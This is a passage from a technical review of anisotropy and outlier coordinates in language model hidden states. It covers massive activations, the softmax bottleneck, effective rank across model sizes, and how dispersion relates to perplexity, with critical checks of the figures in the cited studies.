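The average cosine changes across layers in quite different ways in each model. RoBERTa reaches a high value early and stays there, XLNet is close to isotropic until the middle of the network, and GPT-2 dips before its final jump. GPT-2's values are also lower than those measured in 2019, which came from single sentences instead of longer passages. The average cosine therefore depends on both the model and the texts.

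*The Shape of Learning* (2023) measures anisotropy as the share of variance in the first principal component after subtracting the mean. In decoders, which predict the next token as GPT-2 does, this share peaks in the middle layers, and the peak grows as training continues, according to AIRI, the research institute behind the study. In encoders such as BERT, the share stays low in almost every layer. GPT-2's shared offset, however, is largest relative to the vectors' length in the last layer.

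### Outlier coordinates

In most of the hidden layers in the table, one coordinate out of 768 contributes most of the average cosine. XLNet is the most extreme case. In its last layer, one coordinate averages 180.0, while the others average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. That coordinate adds about 180² = 32,400 to a vector's squared length, and the other 767 together add about 460. If the large coordinate were constant, any two vectors would have a cosine of about 32,400/32,860 = 0.986. The measured average is lower, at 0.884, because the coordinate varies widely between tokens.

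Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions. They report that removing the five coordinates that contribute most brings the average cosine to at most 0.25 in every layer of all four models. Their other figures contradict this for GPT-2's input layer, where the average cosine is 0.484. The three largest coordinates contribute 16 per cent of that, and the next two can add at most another 10 per cent, so about 0.36 should remain. GPT-2's input vectors therefore have an offset spread over many coordinates, and the outlier coordinates account for a large share of the average cosine only in later layers. An average cosine of 0.25 is still well above zero, so a weaker shared offset can remain after the outliers are removed.

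A large coordinate that is nearly constant raises every cosine without changing their order, while one that varies also determines which pairs look similar. To separate these effects, *All Bark and No Bite* compares the cosines of the same pairs before and after removing the top coordinates. For word2vec, the cosines without the top coordinate explain 99.8 per cent of the variance in the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, they explain 82 per cent after one coordinate is removed and only 23 per cent after three are. In XLNet's last layer, they explain 3 per cent after one is removed, so cosine similarity there effectively compares vectors on a single coordinate.

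In a 2019 analysis of GPT-2's last layer, the hidden states of the same word in different sentences seemed hardly more alike than those of randomly chosen words. This suggested that context had replaced the word's identity. Removing five coordinates overturned that conclusion, because the same word's hidden states were then clearly more alike than those of random words in every layer of all four models.

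Standardising the coordinates also reveals similarity that dominant coordinates hide. It subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so no coordinate dominates because of its scale. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the cosines of 4,577 word pairs with human ratings of their similarity. Standardising improved the match in almost every layer, except for BERT's early ones, and the last layers then matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates vary so much that they still dominate after centring.

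### The first position and punctuation

The outlier coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to whichever token comes first in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the first tokens (position 0) of different inputs have an average cosine above 0.99. For tokens at other positions, *All Bark and No Bite* reports averages of 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. Its per-layer table averages 0.53 for GPT-2 and 0.68 for RoBERTa over the same layers, and position 0 accounts for too few tokens (less than 1 per cent) to explain the difference. The two reported figures may have been swapped, but both are far below the average for position 0.

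In GPT-2, the first token can attend only to itself, yet unrelated first tokens end up with nearly the same vector. Averaging over other positions makes hidden states similar later in the sequence, but it can't explain the similarity at the first position.

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, linked the persistent outliers in BERT and RoBERTa to position embeddings, which are learned vectors that encode where each token stands in the text. When they trained RoBERTa-base from scratch without position embeddings, the outliers disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they removed the suspected cause and observed the effect. The finding applies to models with learned position embeddings; XLNet and many recent models encode positions differently and still have outliers.

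### Massive activations

Research on recent models distinguishes outlier coordinates, which are extreme for most inputs, from massive activations, which are extreme only for a few tokens. Massive activations reach about a thousand times the average size and occur in a handful of coordinates, usually at the first token or at delimiters such as full stops.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tracked extreme values in the hidden state across the layers of Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, mostly feed-forward networks, add these values. The residual connections carry them through the middle layers, and late blocks cancel them by adding nearly equal values of opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the extreme values appear in the second layer and disappear in the 31st.

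The feed-forward networks in these models multiply two linear functions of their input, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For an affected coordinate k, Sun and colleagues found that the output is approximately

λₖ (s·h)² = λₖ d cos²(s, h)

where h is the normalised input, with squared length d, s is a fixed direction of length 1, and λₖ is very large. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s. A token whose vector lines up with s therefore sets them all off together, in proportions fixed by the λₖ. All other tokens pass through without a spike.

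The next layer normalises the hidden state by dividing it by its length. The few extreme coordinates make up almost all of that length, so after normalisation all affected tokens have nearly the same vector. Sun and colleagues compare these vectors to extra parameters of the model. Attention heads can use them as a fixed target, and many heads put most of their attention weight on these tokens, which are called attention sinks.

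A few massive tokens can distort one measure of anisotropy while barely changing another. Suppose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1, except that one token in 128 has the value 1,000 in the same two coordinates. Two such tokens have a cosine of about 0.998, but such pairs are so rare that the average cosine stays below 0.0001. Variance depends on squared lengths, so these tokens affect it much more. The first principal component accounts for 79 per cent of it, and the participation ratio drops from 4,096 to 1.6. Even with one such token in 512, the first component would account for nearly half the variance.

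This may explain why the centred measure peaks in the middle layers of decoders, where massive activations persist. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Queipo-de Llano and colleagues with a similar theory from 2025, in which massive activations account for both attention sinks and compression valleys. Compression valleys are the middle layers in which hidden states have unusually few effective dimensions.

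Researchers still disagree about how the spikes start. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to a single coordinate in the input of one feed-forward network. The coordinate's position is fixed for each model, and when its value passes a threshold, the network's output contains massive activations. The study also reports that an earlier 2026 explanation holds for only a few models.

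Models don't seem to need massive activations. Sun and colleagues suppressed them by changing how their models normalise hidden states, and the attention sinks remained. They could suppress either the massive activations or the sinks without making the models worse at predicting text.

### What outlier coordinates do in the last layer

Late blocks cancel the massive activations, but the last layer has outlier coordinates of its own. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, looked for these coordinates in eight models by running each on 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They ranked all activations in the layer by size and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1 per cent. Each model had between 4 and 38 such coordinates out of several thousand, and most of them were not outliers in earlier layers.

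They then set all of these coordinates to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. They also counted how many different tokens it predicted across the passages.

| Model | Outlier coordinates | Accuracy, full model (%) | Accuracy, outliers at zero (%) | Different tokens, full model | Different tokens, outliers at zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
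| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Without the outliers, the first five models predicted a wider range of tokens, and predicted frequent ones less often. With only the outliers left, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

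If coordinate k of the last hidden state has nearly the same value c in every context, it adds a nearly fixed amount to each token's logit, equal to c times the k-th entry of that token's output embedding. Macocco and colleagues found that in the outlier coordinates, these entries often correlate with token frequency. When a rare word fits better, the other coordinates outweigh this contribution.

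The same algebra applies to any offset in the last hidden states, however many coordinates it covers. Centring the hidden states, unlike centring the output embeddings, shifts each token's logit by a different amount, so it changes the model's predictions unless something else compensates. An offset in the hidden states can therefore be useful for prediction even though it interferes with cosine comparisons.

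Three models don't fit this account. OPT and Gemma hardly change without their outliers, whose contributions to the logits of the tokens they favour appear to cancel out. StableLM loses a lot of accuracy without its outliers, but it predicts fewer different tokens instead of more. Macocco and colleagues also cite a 2022 study with the opposite result to theirs, in which BERT predicted more frequent tokens after its extreme coordinates were removed.

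Timkey and van Schijndel had found, by contrast, that zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in the last layers of two older models, GPT-2 and XLNet, barely changed the predicted probabilities. The two studies used different models, and Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate at a time, whereas Macocco and colleagues zeroed the whole group. Timkey and van Schijndel also zeroed each coordinate by setting its gain and shift in layer normalisation to zero. Layer normalisation divides by the spread of all the coordinates before it applies the gains, so the large coordinate still shrank the others, and the test did not measure any effect of that shrinking.

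### Pythia and models without attention

*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) directly contradicts *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*. Machina and Mercer found that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. They traced this to the final layer normalisation, which changes during training in a way that spreads the vectors out.

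One family of exceptions shows that a Transformer trained on ordinary text need not produce anisotropic vectors at its output. The exception may be limited to the output, however, because the learned gains of layer normalisation can even out vectors that were very uneven before it. Pythia 12B still has the 36 outlier coordinates in the table above.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, measured Pythia's hidden states layer by layer and found them strongly anisotropic compared with those of state-space models. Instead of attention, a state-space model such as Mamba uses a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary of the text so far that is updated at each token. Like a Transformer, it also has a hidden state for every token, to which each layer adds its output.

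The comparison used about 500,000 of these hidden states per model and layer. The Transformers Pythia 1.4B and Falcon 7B had much lower IsoScores and far more of their variance in the first principal component than Mamba 1.4B and FalconMamba 7B. Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern. For Pythia 1.4B and Mamba 1.4B, the figures varied by about 1 per cent or less across five samples of text.

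Separately trained models differ in more than architecture, so differences in their geometry may not come from architecture alone. Kulkarni and colleagues found, for example, that batch size and weight decay strongly affect the effective rank of the output embeddings. The hybrid model Jamba2 avoids this problem because its attention and Mamba layers were trained together. The first component's share of the variance jumps after each attention layer, then declines over the Mamba layers that follow. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz write that IsoScore also rises after attention layers. This is probably a slip, since they describe the change as a move towards the geometry of Transformers.

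They take this as strong evidence that attention causes the effect. The result does locate the change within the network, but a Transformer layer also contains a feed-forward network, which is the main source of massive activations in the Llama and Qwen models. A few tokens with such activations would be enough to produce a dominant first component. Leaving out first tokens and delimiters would test whether the difference between the architectures holds for ordinary tokens.

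Pythia and Mamba seem to store information in similar ways, although their hidden states are distributed differently. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compressed single hidden states to between 64 and 512 numbers and put the reconstructions back into the models, predictions got worse by similar amounts in both, except at Mamba's last layer. Classifiers that read facts from the hidden states, such as a person's occupation, needed about the same number of dimensions in both models. Removing the top principal components hurt these classifiers about equally, although the first component holds much more variance in Pythia. The nearest neighbours of tokens also overlapped strongly between the two models. In Pythia, this local structure was in place after about 4 per cent of training, while IsoScore took about 25 per cent to settle.

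### A cosine of 0.9999 in Mamba

*Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that Mamba's vectors are well spread out. Wagh and Singh ran sentences through Mamba 130M and found an average cosine of 0.9999 between their vectors. The vectors for "The cat sat on the mat" and a sentence about quantum entanglement had nearly identical first eight coordinates.

These vectors come from the recurrent state, the running summary inside a layer, whereas Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured the hidden states passed between layers. Mamba applies further learned transformations to the recurrent state before adding the result to the hidden state, so one can have a large offset while the other doesn't. For ten unrelated sentences, Wagh and Singh found an average cosine of 0.9999 between the recurrent states, but only 0.453 between averages of the model's token outputs.

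The measures also differ. An average cosine of 0.9999 means the offset is about 100 times as long as a typical vector's deviation from the mean. IsoScore does not depend on that offset, and the deviations could still be spread evenly in all directions, so the two results would be compatible even for the same vectors.

The figure of 0.453 depends heavily on the sentences used. On 1,500 sentence pairs from STS-B, a standard test of similarity in meaning, the same averaged outputs had a mean cosine of 0.9966, and RoBERTa's averaged vectors reached 0.984. Many of those pairs are related in meaning, so these figures aren't a baseline for random sentences.

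Wagh and Singh suggest that the offset arises because the recurrent state decays slowly and every input enters it through similar weights, so the same direction keeps building up. They did not test this, and they studied only one small model.

They also argue that the near-constant vectors are useless to a classifier, but the vectors' small deviations from the shared direction still carry usable information about the sentence. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, a small classifier trained on the recurrent states did label all 1,043 sentences acceptable, including the 322 that weren't. But with the same kind of vector, a classifier judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly 79.0 per cent of the time, against 84.4 per cent with averaged outputs, on a test with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. On STS-B, cosines between recurrent states matched human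 ratings slightly better than cosines between averaged outputs, with rank correlations of 0.281 and 0.236.

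## Comparisons across model size and width

Larger language models usually have wider vectors, more layers and more parameters per layer than smaller ones, so a difference in geometry between them could come from any of these. Hidden states near the output tend to be less alike in larger models, but in the middle layers larger models can be at least as anisotropic as smaller ones.

### Condensation in small and large models

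Liu and colleagues compared sizes within five model families: GPT-2, Bloom, Qwen1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. As with the Olmo-3 checkpoints, they measured the rank correlation between layer number and the average cosine within a passage. Within each family, larger models tended to have lower correlations. The cosines climbed with depth in Qwen3-0.6B, though less steeply than in the smallest GPT-2. In GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, they either stayed moderate or rose early and then slowly fell. The trend was the same on biomedical texts, film reviews and passages from a reading test.

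This measure ignores how high the cosines are, so it can rank two models in the opposite order from their average cosines. If the average cosine in a 12-layer model rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.30, the correlation is 1. If the average in a 40-layer model rises from 0.40 to 0.80 over the first ten layers, reaches 0.90 at the eleventh and then falls slowly to 0.85, the correlation is only 0.16. Yet the hidden states at every layer of the larger model are more alike than those at any layer of the smaller one.

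Liu and colleagues also averaged the cosine over the last few layers. This average showed the same trend with size, but less clearly, so they preferred the rank correlation. The cosines near the output therefore fall with size in these families, but by less than the correlations suggest.

Comparisons across the Bloom models depend heavily on the measure used. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured hidden states in 21 models on the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages. They drew random pairs from the whole collection instead of from one text. In the smallest Bloom model, with 560 million parameters, the average cosine did not exceed 0.86 at any layer. In the 7.1-billion-parameter model, it was 0.95 at layer 16 of 30.

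The average cosine over a whole collection is also a lower bound on the average cosine within texts. If mₖ is the mean of the unit-length vectors in text k, the average cosine within texts is the average of ‖mₖ‖². This can't be smaller than the squared length of the average of the mₖ, which is the average cosine over the whole collection. Within single sentences, hidden states in the middle of the larger Bloom model must therefore have an average cosine of at least about 0.95. Yet Liu and colleagues count this family among those in which larger models condense less. The two results can both hold because a long plateau followed by a drop gives a low rank correlation, however high the plateau is. Holmström and colleagues found this pattern in most families, with cosines that rise quickly, stay high for most of the network and drop sharply in the last two layers.

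### Changing only the feed-forward width

GPT-2 XL has more than twice as many dimensions as the smallest GPT-2 and four times as many layers, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. To test the effect of size separately, Liu and colleagues trained four GPT-2-like models with the same hidden-state dimension, number of layers, data and training settings, and varied only the width of the feed-forward networks. The models with wider feed-forward networks again condensed less.

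The random-vector baseline can't explain this result, because it depends on the dimension of the hidden states, which didn't change. Extra parameters elsewhere in the network were enough to produce the trend. This is better evidence than a comparison of released models, though it comes from very short training runs. Each model was trained on 1 billion tokens, or about 1,900 steps at roughly 524,000 tokens per batch, with a peak learning rate of 0.00001. Adam usually moves a weight by at most about the learning rate in one step, and the learning rate decayed over the run, so a typical weight could move by about 0.01 in total. GPT-2's weights usually start with a standard deviation of 0.02. If these models started the same way, most of their weights ended close to their initial values.

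Condensation is already present at initialisation. GPT-2's usual initialisation doesn't shrink the weights when the feed-forward network gets wider, so a network four times as wide adds a vector about twice as long to each hidden state. This could change the cosines before the model has learned anything. Measuring the cosines in the four models at step zero would show how much of the difference comes from training.

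### Distilled models

If large models have more dispersed hidden states, a small model trained to imitate a large one, a process called distillation, might acquire that dispersion too. Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models distilled from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The distilled models' hidden states condensed about as much as those of ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

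Liu and colleagues attribute this to the distillation loss, which pushes the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's and places no direct constraint on hidden states. But DeepSeek made these models without such a loss, by fine-tuning existing Qwen2.5 models on text that R1 had generated. The comparison therefore shows that this kind of fine-tuning leaves the geometry of an already trained model mostly unchanged. A small model trained from the start to match a large model's probabilities might have a different geometry.

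### Small Pythia models late in training

In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) computed the average cosine between hidden states at each layer of GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Gemma models of different sizes. Most layers were anisotropic to some extent at every size. The models split into two groups only at the last layer, where some were nearly isotropic and the others highly anisotropic. In the Pythia family, the highly anisotropic models were those with 160 million parameters or fewer.

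These small models also got worse late in training. Pythia includes many checkpoints from each training run, so Godey and colleagues could follow the loss on 50,000 tokens of the training data. In models of up to 410 million parameters, the loss fell and then rose again, which they call saturation. The 160M model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 40.3 per cent at its best checkpoint to 38.0 per cent at the end, and its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 79.6 to 73.4 per cent. The small models' final losses were on average 8 per cent higher than those extrapolated from larger models.

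In the small models, the average cosine in the last layer jumped at about the same point in training as the loss began to rise. The singular values of the output embeddings became steadily more even during training, until one abruptly grew much larger than the rest. The embeddings' effective rank therefore rose until shortly before the collapse. The dominant singular value could come from a large offset shared by the embeddings, or from embeddings spread far in both directions along one axis through the origin.

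Anisotropy and saturation don't always occur together. The loss also rose late in training for the 410M model, whose last layer stayed nearly isotropic. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the smaller models got more training relative to their size, with roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 160M model and 25 for the 12B model. This may be why the small models saturated.

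### The softmax bottleneck

Godey and colleagues propose that both changes come from an output layer that is too narrow. Their account builds on the softmax bottleneck, which Yang and colleagues described in 2018. With d-dimensional hidden states, the log-probability of token i in context c is

log p(i | c) = eᵢ·h_c − log Z(c)

where eᵢ is the token's output embedding, h_c the last hidden state and Z(c) the sum in the softmax. Now put these values in a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. The dot products form a matrix of rank at most d, and subtracting one number from each row adds at most 1 to the rank. If the true log-probabilities of language form a matrix of higher rank, no choice of hidden states and output embeddings reproduces them exactly.

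The limit is easiest to see with d = 1. Each token has a single number eᵢ, and each context has a single number h. If h is positive, the token with the largest eᵢ gets the highest probability, and if h is negative, the token with the smallest eᵢ does. A token whose eᵢ is in between can never be the most likely, however long the model trains.

To find out how much width the output layer needs, Godey and colleagues froze all the layers below the output in pretrained Pythia models and Llama-7B, then trained new output layers of restricted rank on about 150 million tokens. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. This threshold lies between the widths of the 160M Pythia model (768 dimensions) and the 410M model (1,024).

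This experiment changes only the rank of the output layer, so it shows that a low rank hurts these models. But the frozen hidden states came from models trained with a full-rank output layer. A model trained with a low-rank output layer from the start could learn hidden states that suit that layer, and might perform well with fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

A second estimate suggests that language needs far more dimensions. Godey and colleagues counted which tokens follow each sequence of four tokens in several collections of text, and measured how well a low-rank matrix could approximate the resulting probabilities. The error halved with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions and became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000. However, these are ranks of probabilities, whereas the bottleneck limits the rank of log-probabilities, and the exponential in the softmax can turn a low-rank matrix into a high-rank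 one. For example, if all the output embeddings lie at different points on a circle (d = 2), a long hidden state pointing at one of them gives that token almost all the probability. With one such context per token, these two dimensions produce a probability matrix that is nearly the identity, whose rank equals the size of the vocabulary.

The bottleneck is therefore a good explanation for why small models predict less well, but it doesn't explain why a narrow output layer should make hidden states point the same way. The evidence for that link is that the changes coincide in a few Pythia models. OPT-125M is a counterexample, because its last layer isn't strongly anisotropic even though its hidden states also have 768 dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 has the same width and an anisotropic last layer, but Godey and colleagues had no training checkpoints for it, so they couldn't tell whether it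 had saturated.

### How much of an added width carries variance

Adding width helps with a bottleneck only if the model uses the new dimensions. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) studied whether it does so inside the feed-forward network, which expands each hidden state into a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. They measured the wide vector just before the projection. Its dimension is separate from that of the hidden states.

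They trained Llama-style models in three sizes, each with eight feed-forward widths ranging from one to eight times the hidden-state dimension. For every model, they computed the participation ratio, which they call hard rank, and the entropy-based effective rank, which they call soft rank. The table lists hard rank before soft rank.

| Width multiple | 70M model | 130M model | 250M model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
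| 1 | 11 / 112 | 14 / 135 | 20 / 221 |
| 2 | 21 / 274 | 30 / 442 | 65 / 655 |
| 2.67 | 14 / 271 | 32 / 525 | 26 / 514 |
| 4 | 13 / 338 | 25 / 582 | 29 / 717 |
| 5 | 10 / 293 | 50 / 1,184 | 59 / 1,136 |
| 6 | 11 / 344 | 31 / 964 | 23 / 764 |
| 7 | 48 / 955 | 76 / 1,521 | 66 / 1,593 |
| 8 | 46 / 975 | 53 / 1,257 | 80 / 1,777 |

Jha and Reagen fitted power laws in which rank grows as width raised to an exponent β, so a β of 1 means that rank grows in proportion to width. In the three models, β was 0.87, 1.07 and 0.87 for soft rank, and 0.44, 0.60 and 0.41 for hard rank. They conclude that widening a feed-forward network mostly adds directions with little variance, while the number of dominant directions grows much more slowly.

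The hard-rank exponents are very uncertain. In the 70M model, hard rank is 11 at both one and six times the base width, but 48 at seven times. The confidence intervals for the 70M and 250M models are 0.45 ± 0.78 and 0.41 ± 0.67, which include both 0 (no growth) and 1 (growth in proportion to width). The 130M model provides the clearest evidence of growth, with an interval of 0.60 ± 0.41.

Some difference between the two exponents would also arise without any change in how the model uses its width, because soft rank gives more weight to small eigenvalues than the participation ratio does. For example, if the i-th eigenvalue is always 1/i, extending the spectrum from 768 to 6,144 dimensions raises the soft rank from about 152 to 552 but the participation ratio only from 32 to 53, even though the largest eigenvalues keep the same relative sizes. The activation spectra that Jha and Reagen measured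 fell somewhat faster than this.

Architecture also affects these exponents. Moving layer normalisation to after each block lowered the soft-rank exponents to between 0.71 and 0.82 in the two smaller models. In the 250M model, the same change made training fail at larger widths. Almost all the variance collapsed into one or two directions, leaving the extra width unused, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 27 at the base width to more than 1,400 at 2.67 times that width. After Jha and Reagen normalised the feed-forward weights, the wider model trained properly and reached a perplexity of 25.

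Liu and colleagues changed the same part of the network but measured the hidden states, so the two experiments don't conflict. A wider feed-forward network can concentrate its variance in a smaller share of its dimensions and still add vectors that make the hidden states less alike.

Hidden states themselves also seem to carry variance in only a small share of their available dimensions. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) reports effective ranks between about 43 and 182 in trained models with 2,880 or 4,096 dimensions. *When Less is More* (2026) follows effective rank across model sizes, but for memory tokens, the few vectors into which a model is trained to compress a long text for another model to read. From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B, the width grew fivefold, from 1,024 to 5,120, while the effective rank of the memory tokens rose from 857 to 1,169, falling from 84 to 23 per cent of the width.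 Part of this levelling-off could be a sampling effect if every model had the same limited number of memory tokens, because the effective rank of a sample can't exceed the number of vectors in it.

### Variance and influence on the output

A direction with low variance can still be important to the model. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) tried to count the directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional hidden state that affect the model's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and estimated how strongly each feature influences the model's predictions.

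The participation ratio of these influence scores was about 280. This counts features, from dictionaries of 16,384 to about a million, rather than the model's 2,304 dimensions, and it describes how unevenly influence is divided among those features. Sarkar and Deka estimate that about 1,990 dimensions affect the output, or 86 per cent of the width. They extrapolated this figure from dictionaries of increasing size, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 545 to 5,130. Because the upper end is more than twice the actual number of dimensions, the estimate is compatible with the model using about a quarter of its width or all of it.

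Sarkar and Deka also argue that this number doesn't grow with model size, because they counted 328 influential features in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. As they acknowledge, their method guarantees this match, because they set the threshold in each model so that 2 per cent of 16,384 features, or 328, would pass. A better argument is that the scores have a similar distribution in both models, since applying the larger model's threshold to the smaller one gives 336 features. But they tested only one dictionary size for the larger model, so they couldn't extrapolate to a number of dimensions for it.

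### Large models with nearly all their variance in two directions

The multilingual comparison by Holmström and colleagues provides the clearest exceptions to the idea that larger models are more dispersed. Besides the average cosine, they counted how many principal components they needed to cover 98 per cent of the variance in the hidden states. They took this count at one middle or early layer per model, usually the one where a measure of overlap between languages peaked. They also measured transfer, by fine-tuning each model on English examples of five tasks and testing it in other languages. These are the results for six of the models:

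| Model | Width | Components for 98% of variance | Average cosine | Transfer score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 1,702 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 3,477 | 0.99 | 0.41 |

All five Qwen3 models needed only two components, although their widths ranged from 1,024 to 5,120. The true number may be one, because the method never reports fewer than two. In Bloom, the smallest model has the lowest average cosine and the most components, the reverse of the usual trend on both measures. Instruction fine-tuning reduced that model from 20 components to 2 without changing its width.

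In OPT and XGLM, by contrast, the number of components mostly grew with width. OPT-1.3B needed 1,753 of its 2,048 dimensions and OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 of 4,096, about 85 per cent in both cases. Qwen3-8B has the same width as OPT-6.7B and the same average cosine of 0.99, but it needed at most two components. OPT-6.7B's vectors resemble the round cloud far from the origin, while Qwen3-8B's are also far from the origin but have a needle-like spread around their mean.

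Massive activations on the first token of each sentence could explain the low counts, since they can put nearly all the variance into one component at any width. Holmström and colleagues didn't test this, but their results with language classifiers are consistent with it. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, a classifier given only the top components identified a token's language no better than chance, while one given only the remaining components was right at least 96 per cent of the time. But massive activations can't explain the average cosine of 0.99, because most random pairs consist of two ordinary tokens. Ordinary tokens must therefore also share a direction.

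Qwen3 and SmolLM3 transferred best between languages even though their variance was concentrated in the fewest components. This doesn't show that concentration helps, because the model families also learned from very different data. Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, while OPT trained on 180 billion tokens of mostly English text.

### The token embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B

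Another apparent exception comes from token embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) compared the input embeddings of six models and reported that those of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, were about 60 times more anisotropic than those of the next most anisotropic model. That comparison leaves out SmolLM2-135M, the smallest of the six, and the factor is 10 when it is included.

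The larger problem is that the factor compares the raw lengths of the mean vectors, which depend on the scale of the embeddings. Shravan also reports the average cosine, which doesn't:

| Model | Average cosine | Length of mean vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
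| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

By average cosine, GPT-OSS-120B is in the middle of the group and less anisotropic than Llama-3.2-1B. If all of a model's embeddings had the same length, the relative length of the mean, R, would be the square root of the average cosine, or about 0.22 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.36 for Llama-3.2-1B. Dividing the length of the mean by R then gives a typical embedding length of about 98 for GPT-OSS-120B and about 1 for Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-OSS-120B is therefore an outlier in the scale of its embeddings, which does not measure how their directions are spread.

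The average cosines in this table fit a trend towards more dispersed token embeddings in larger models, with 0.45 for the smallest model and 0.01 for the largest, DeepSeek-V3. But SmolLM2, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 tie their input and output embeddings, while Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 don't. Tied embeddings can pick up the offset that Adam creates in output embeddings, so the difference between the small and large models could come from tying instead of size.

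## Correlations between dispersion and how well models perform

Language models tend to predict a set of texts better when the hidden states of those texts are more dispersed. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, found this in all ten models they tested. But their main result compares texts within each model, so it doesn't establish that a model with more dispersed hidden states is better than another model.

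### Easy and hard texts

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to each actual next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Li and colleagues found that groups of passages with lower perplexity had more dispersed final-layer hidden states. They sorted 100,000 passages of 512 tokens by perplexity and divided the sorted list into groups of, for example, 100. Most passages have middling perplexity, so they picked groups at even intervals along the whole range and computed the dispersion of each group's hidden states. The result held for every combination of model and text type they tested. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, and the texts were Wikipedia articles,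 news stories and biomedical papers.

In Llama-3.2-1B, dispersion had no clear relation to performance in the early layers, but the correlation got stronger with depth. It appeared mainly after pretraining, so it comes from training. Further training on Wikipedia text made the hidden states of that text more dispersed, and updating all the weights had a larger effect than LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

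### What could drive both

One possible explanation is that dispersion in the last layer is partly another measure of the model's confidence. The final normalisation gives hidden states roughly equal lengths, so to become more confident, the model has to turn the hidden state towards the output embedding of a particular token. When the model is less confident, its predictions may stay close to general token frequencies, which leaves the hidden state near the shared direction. This would explain why the correlation is strongest in deep layers and mostly absent before training.

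The passages that a model predicts worst may also have similar hidden states because they are mostly of one kind, such as lists of names. Outlier coordinates are a third possible explanation, since a few of them can determine most of a cosine. Li and colleagues didn't match the groups by topic, subtract the mean or remove outlier coordinates, so their results can't separate these explanations.

They repeated the analysis for three Llama models with the Vendi score, which is the exponential of the entropy of a similarity matrix's eigenvalues, and found the same trend. But if the similarities are cosines, as is usual for embeddings, this score also depends on the common offset. The eigenvalues, divided by the number of texts, add up to 1, and the largest is at least the average cosine. For 100 texts, the maximum possible Vendi score is 100, but it can't exceed about 2.2 if the average cosine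 is 0.9, or about 20 if the average is 0.5. The offset could therefore still be the cause, even though the two measures agree.

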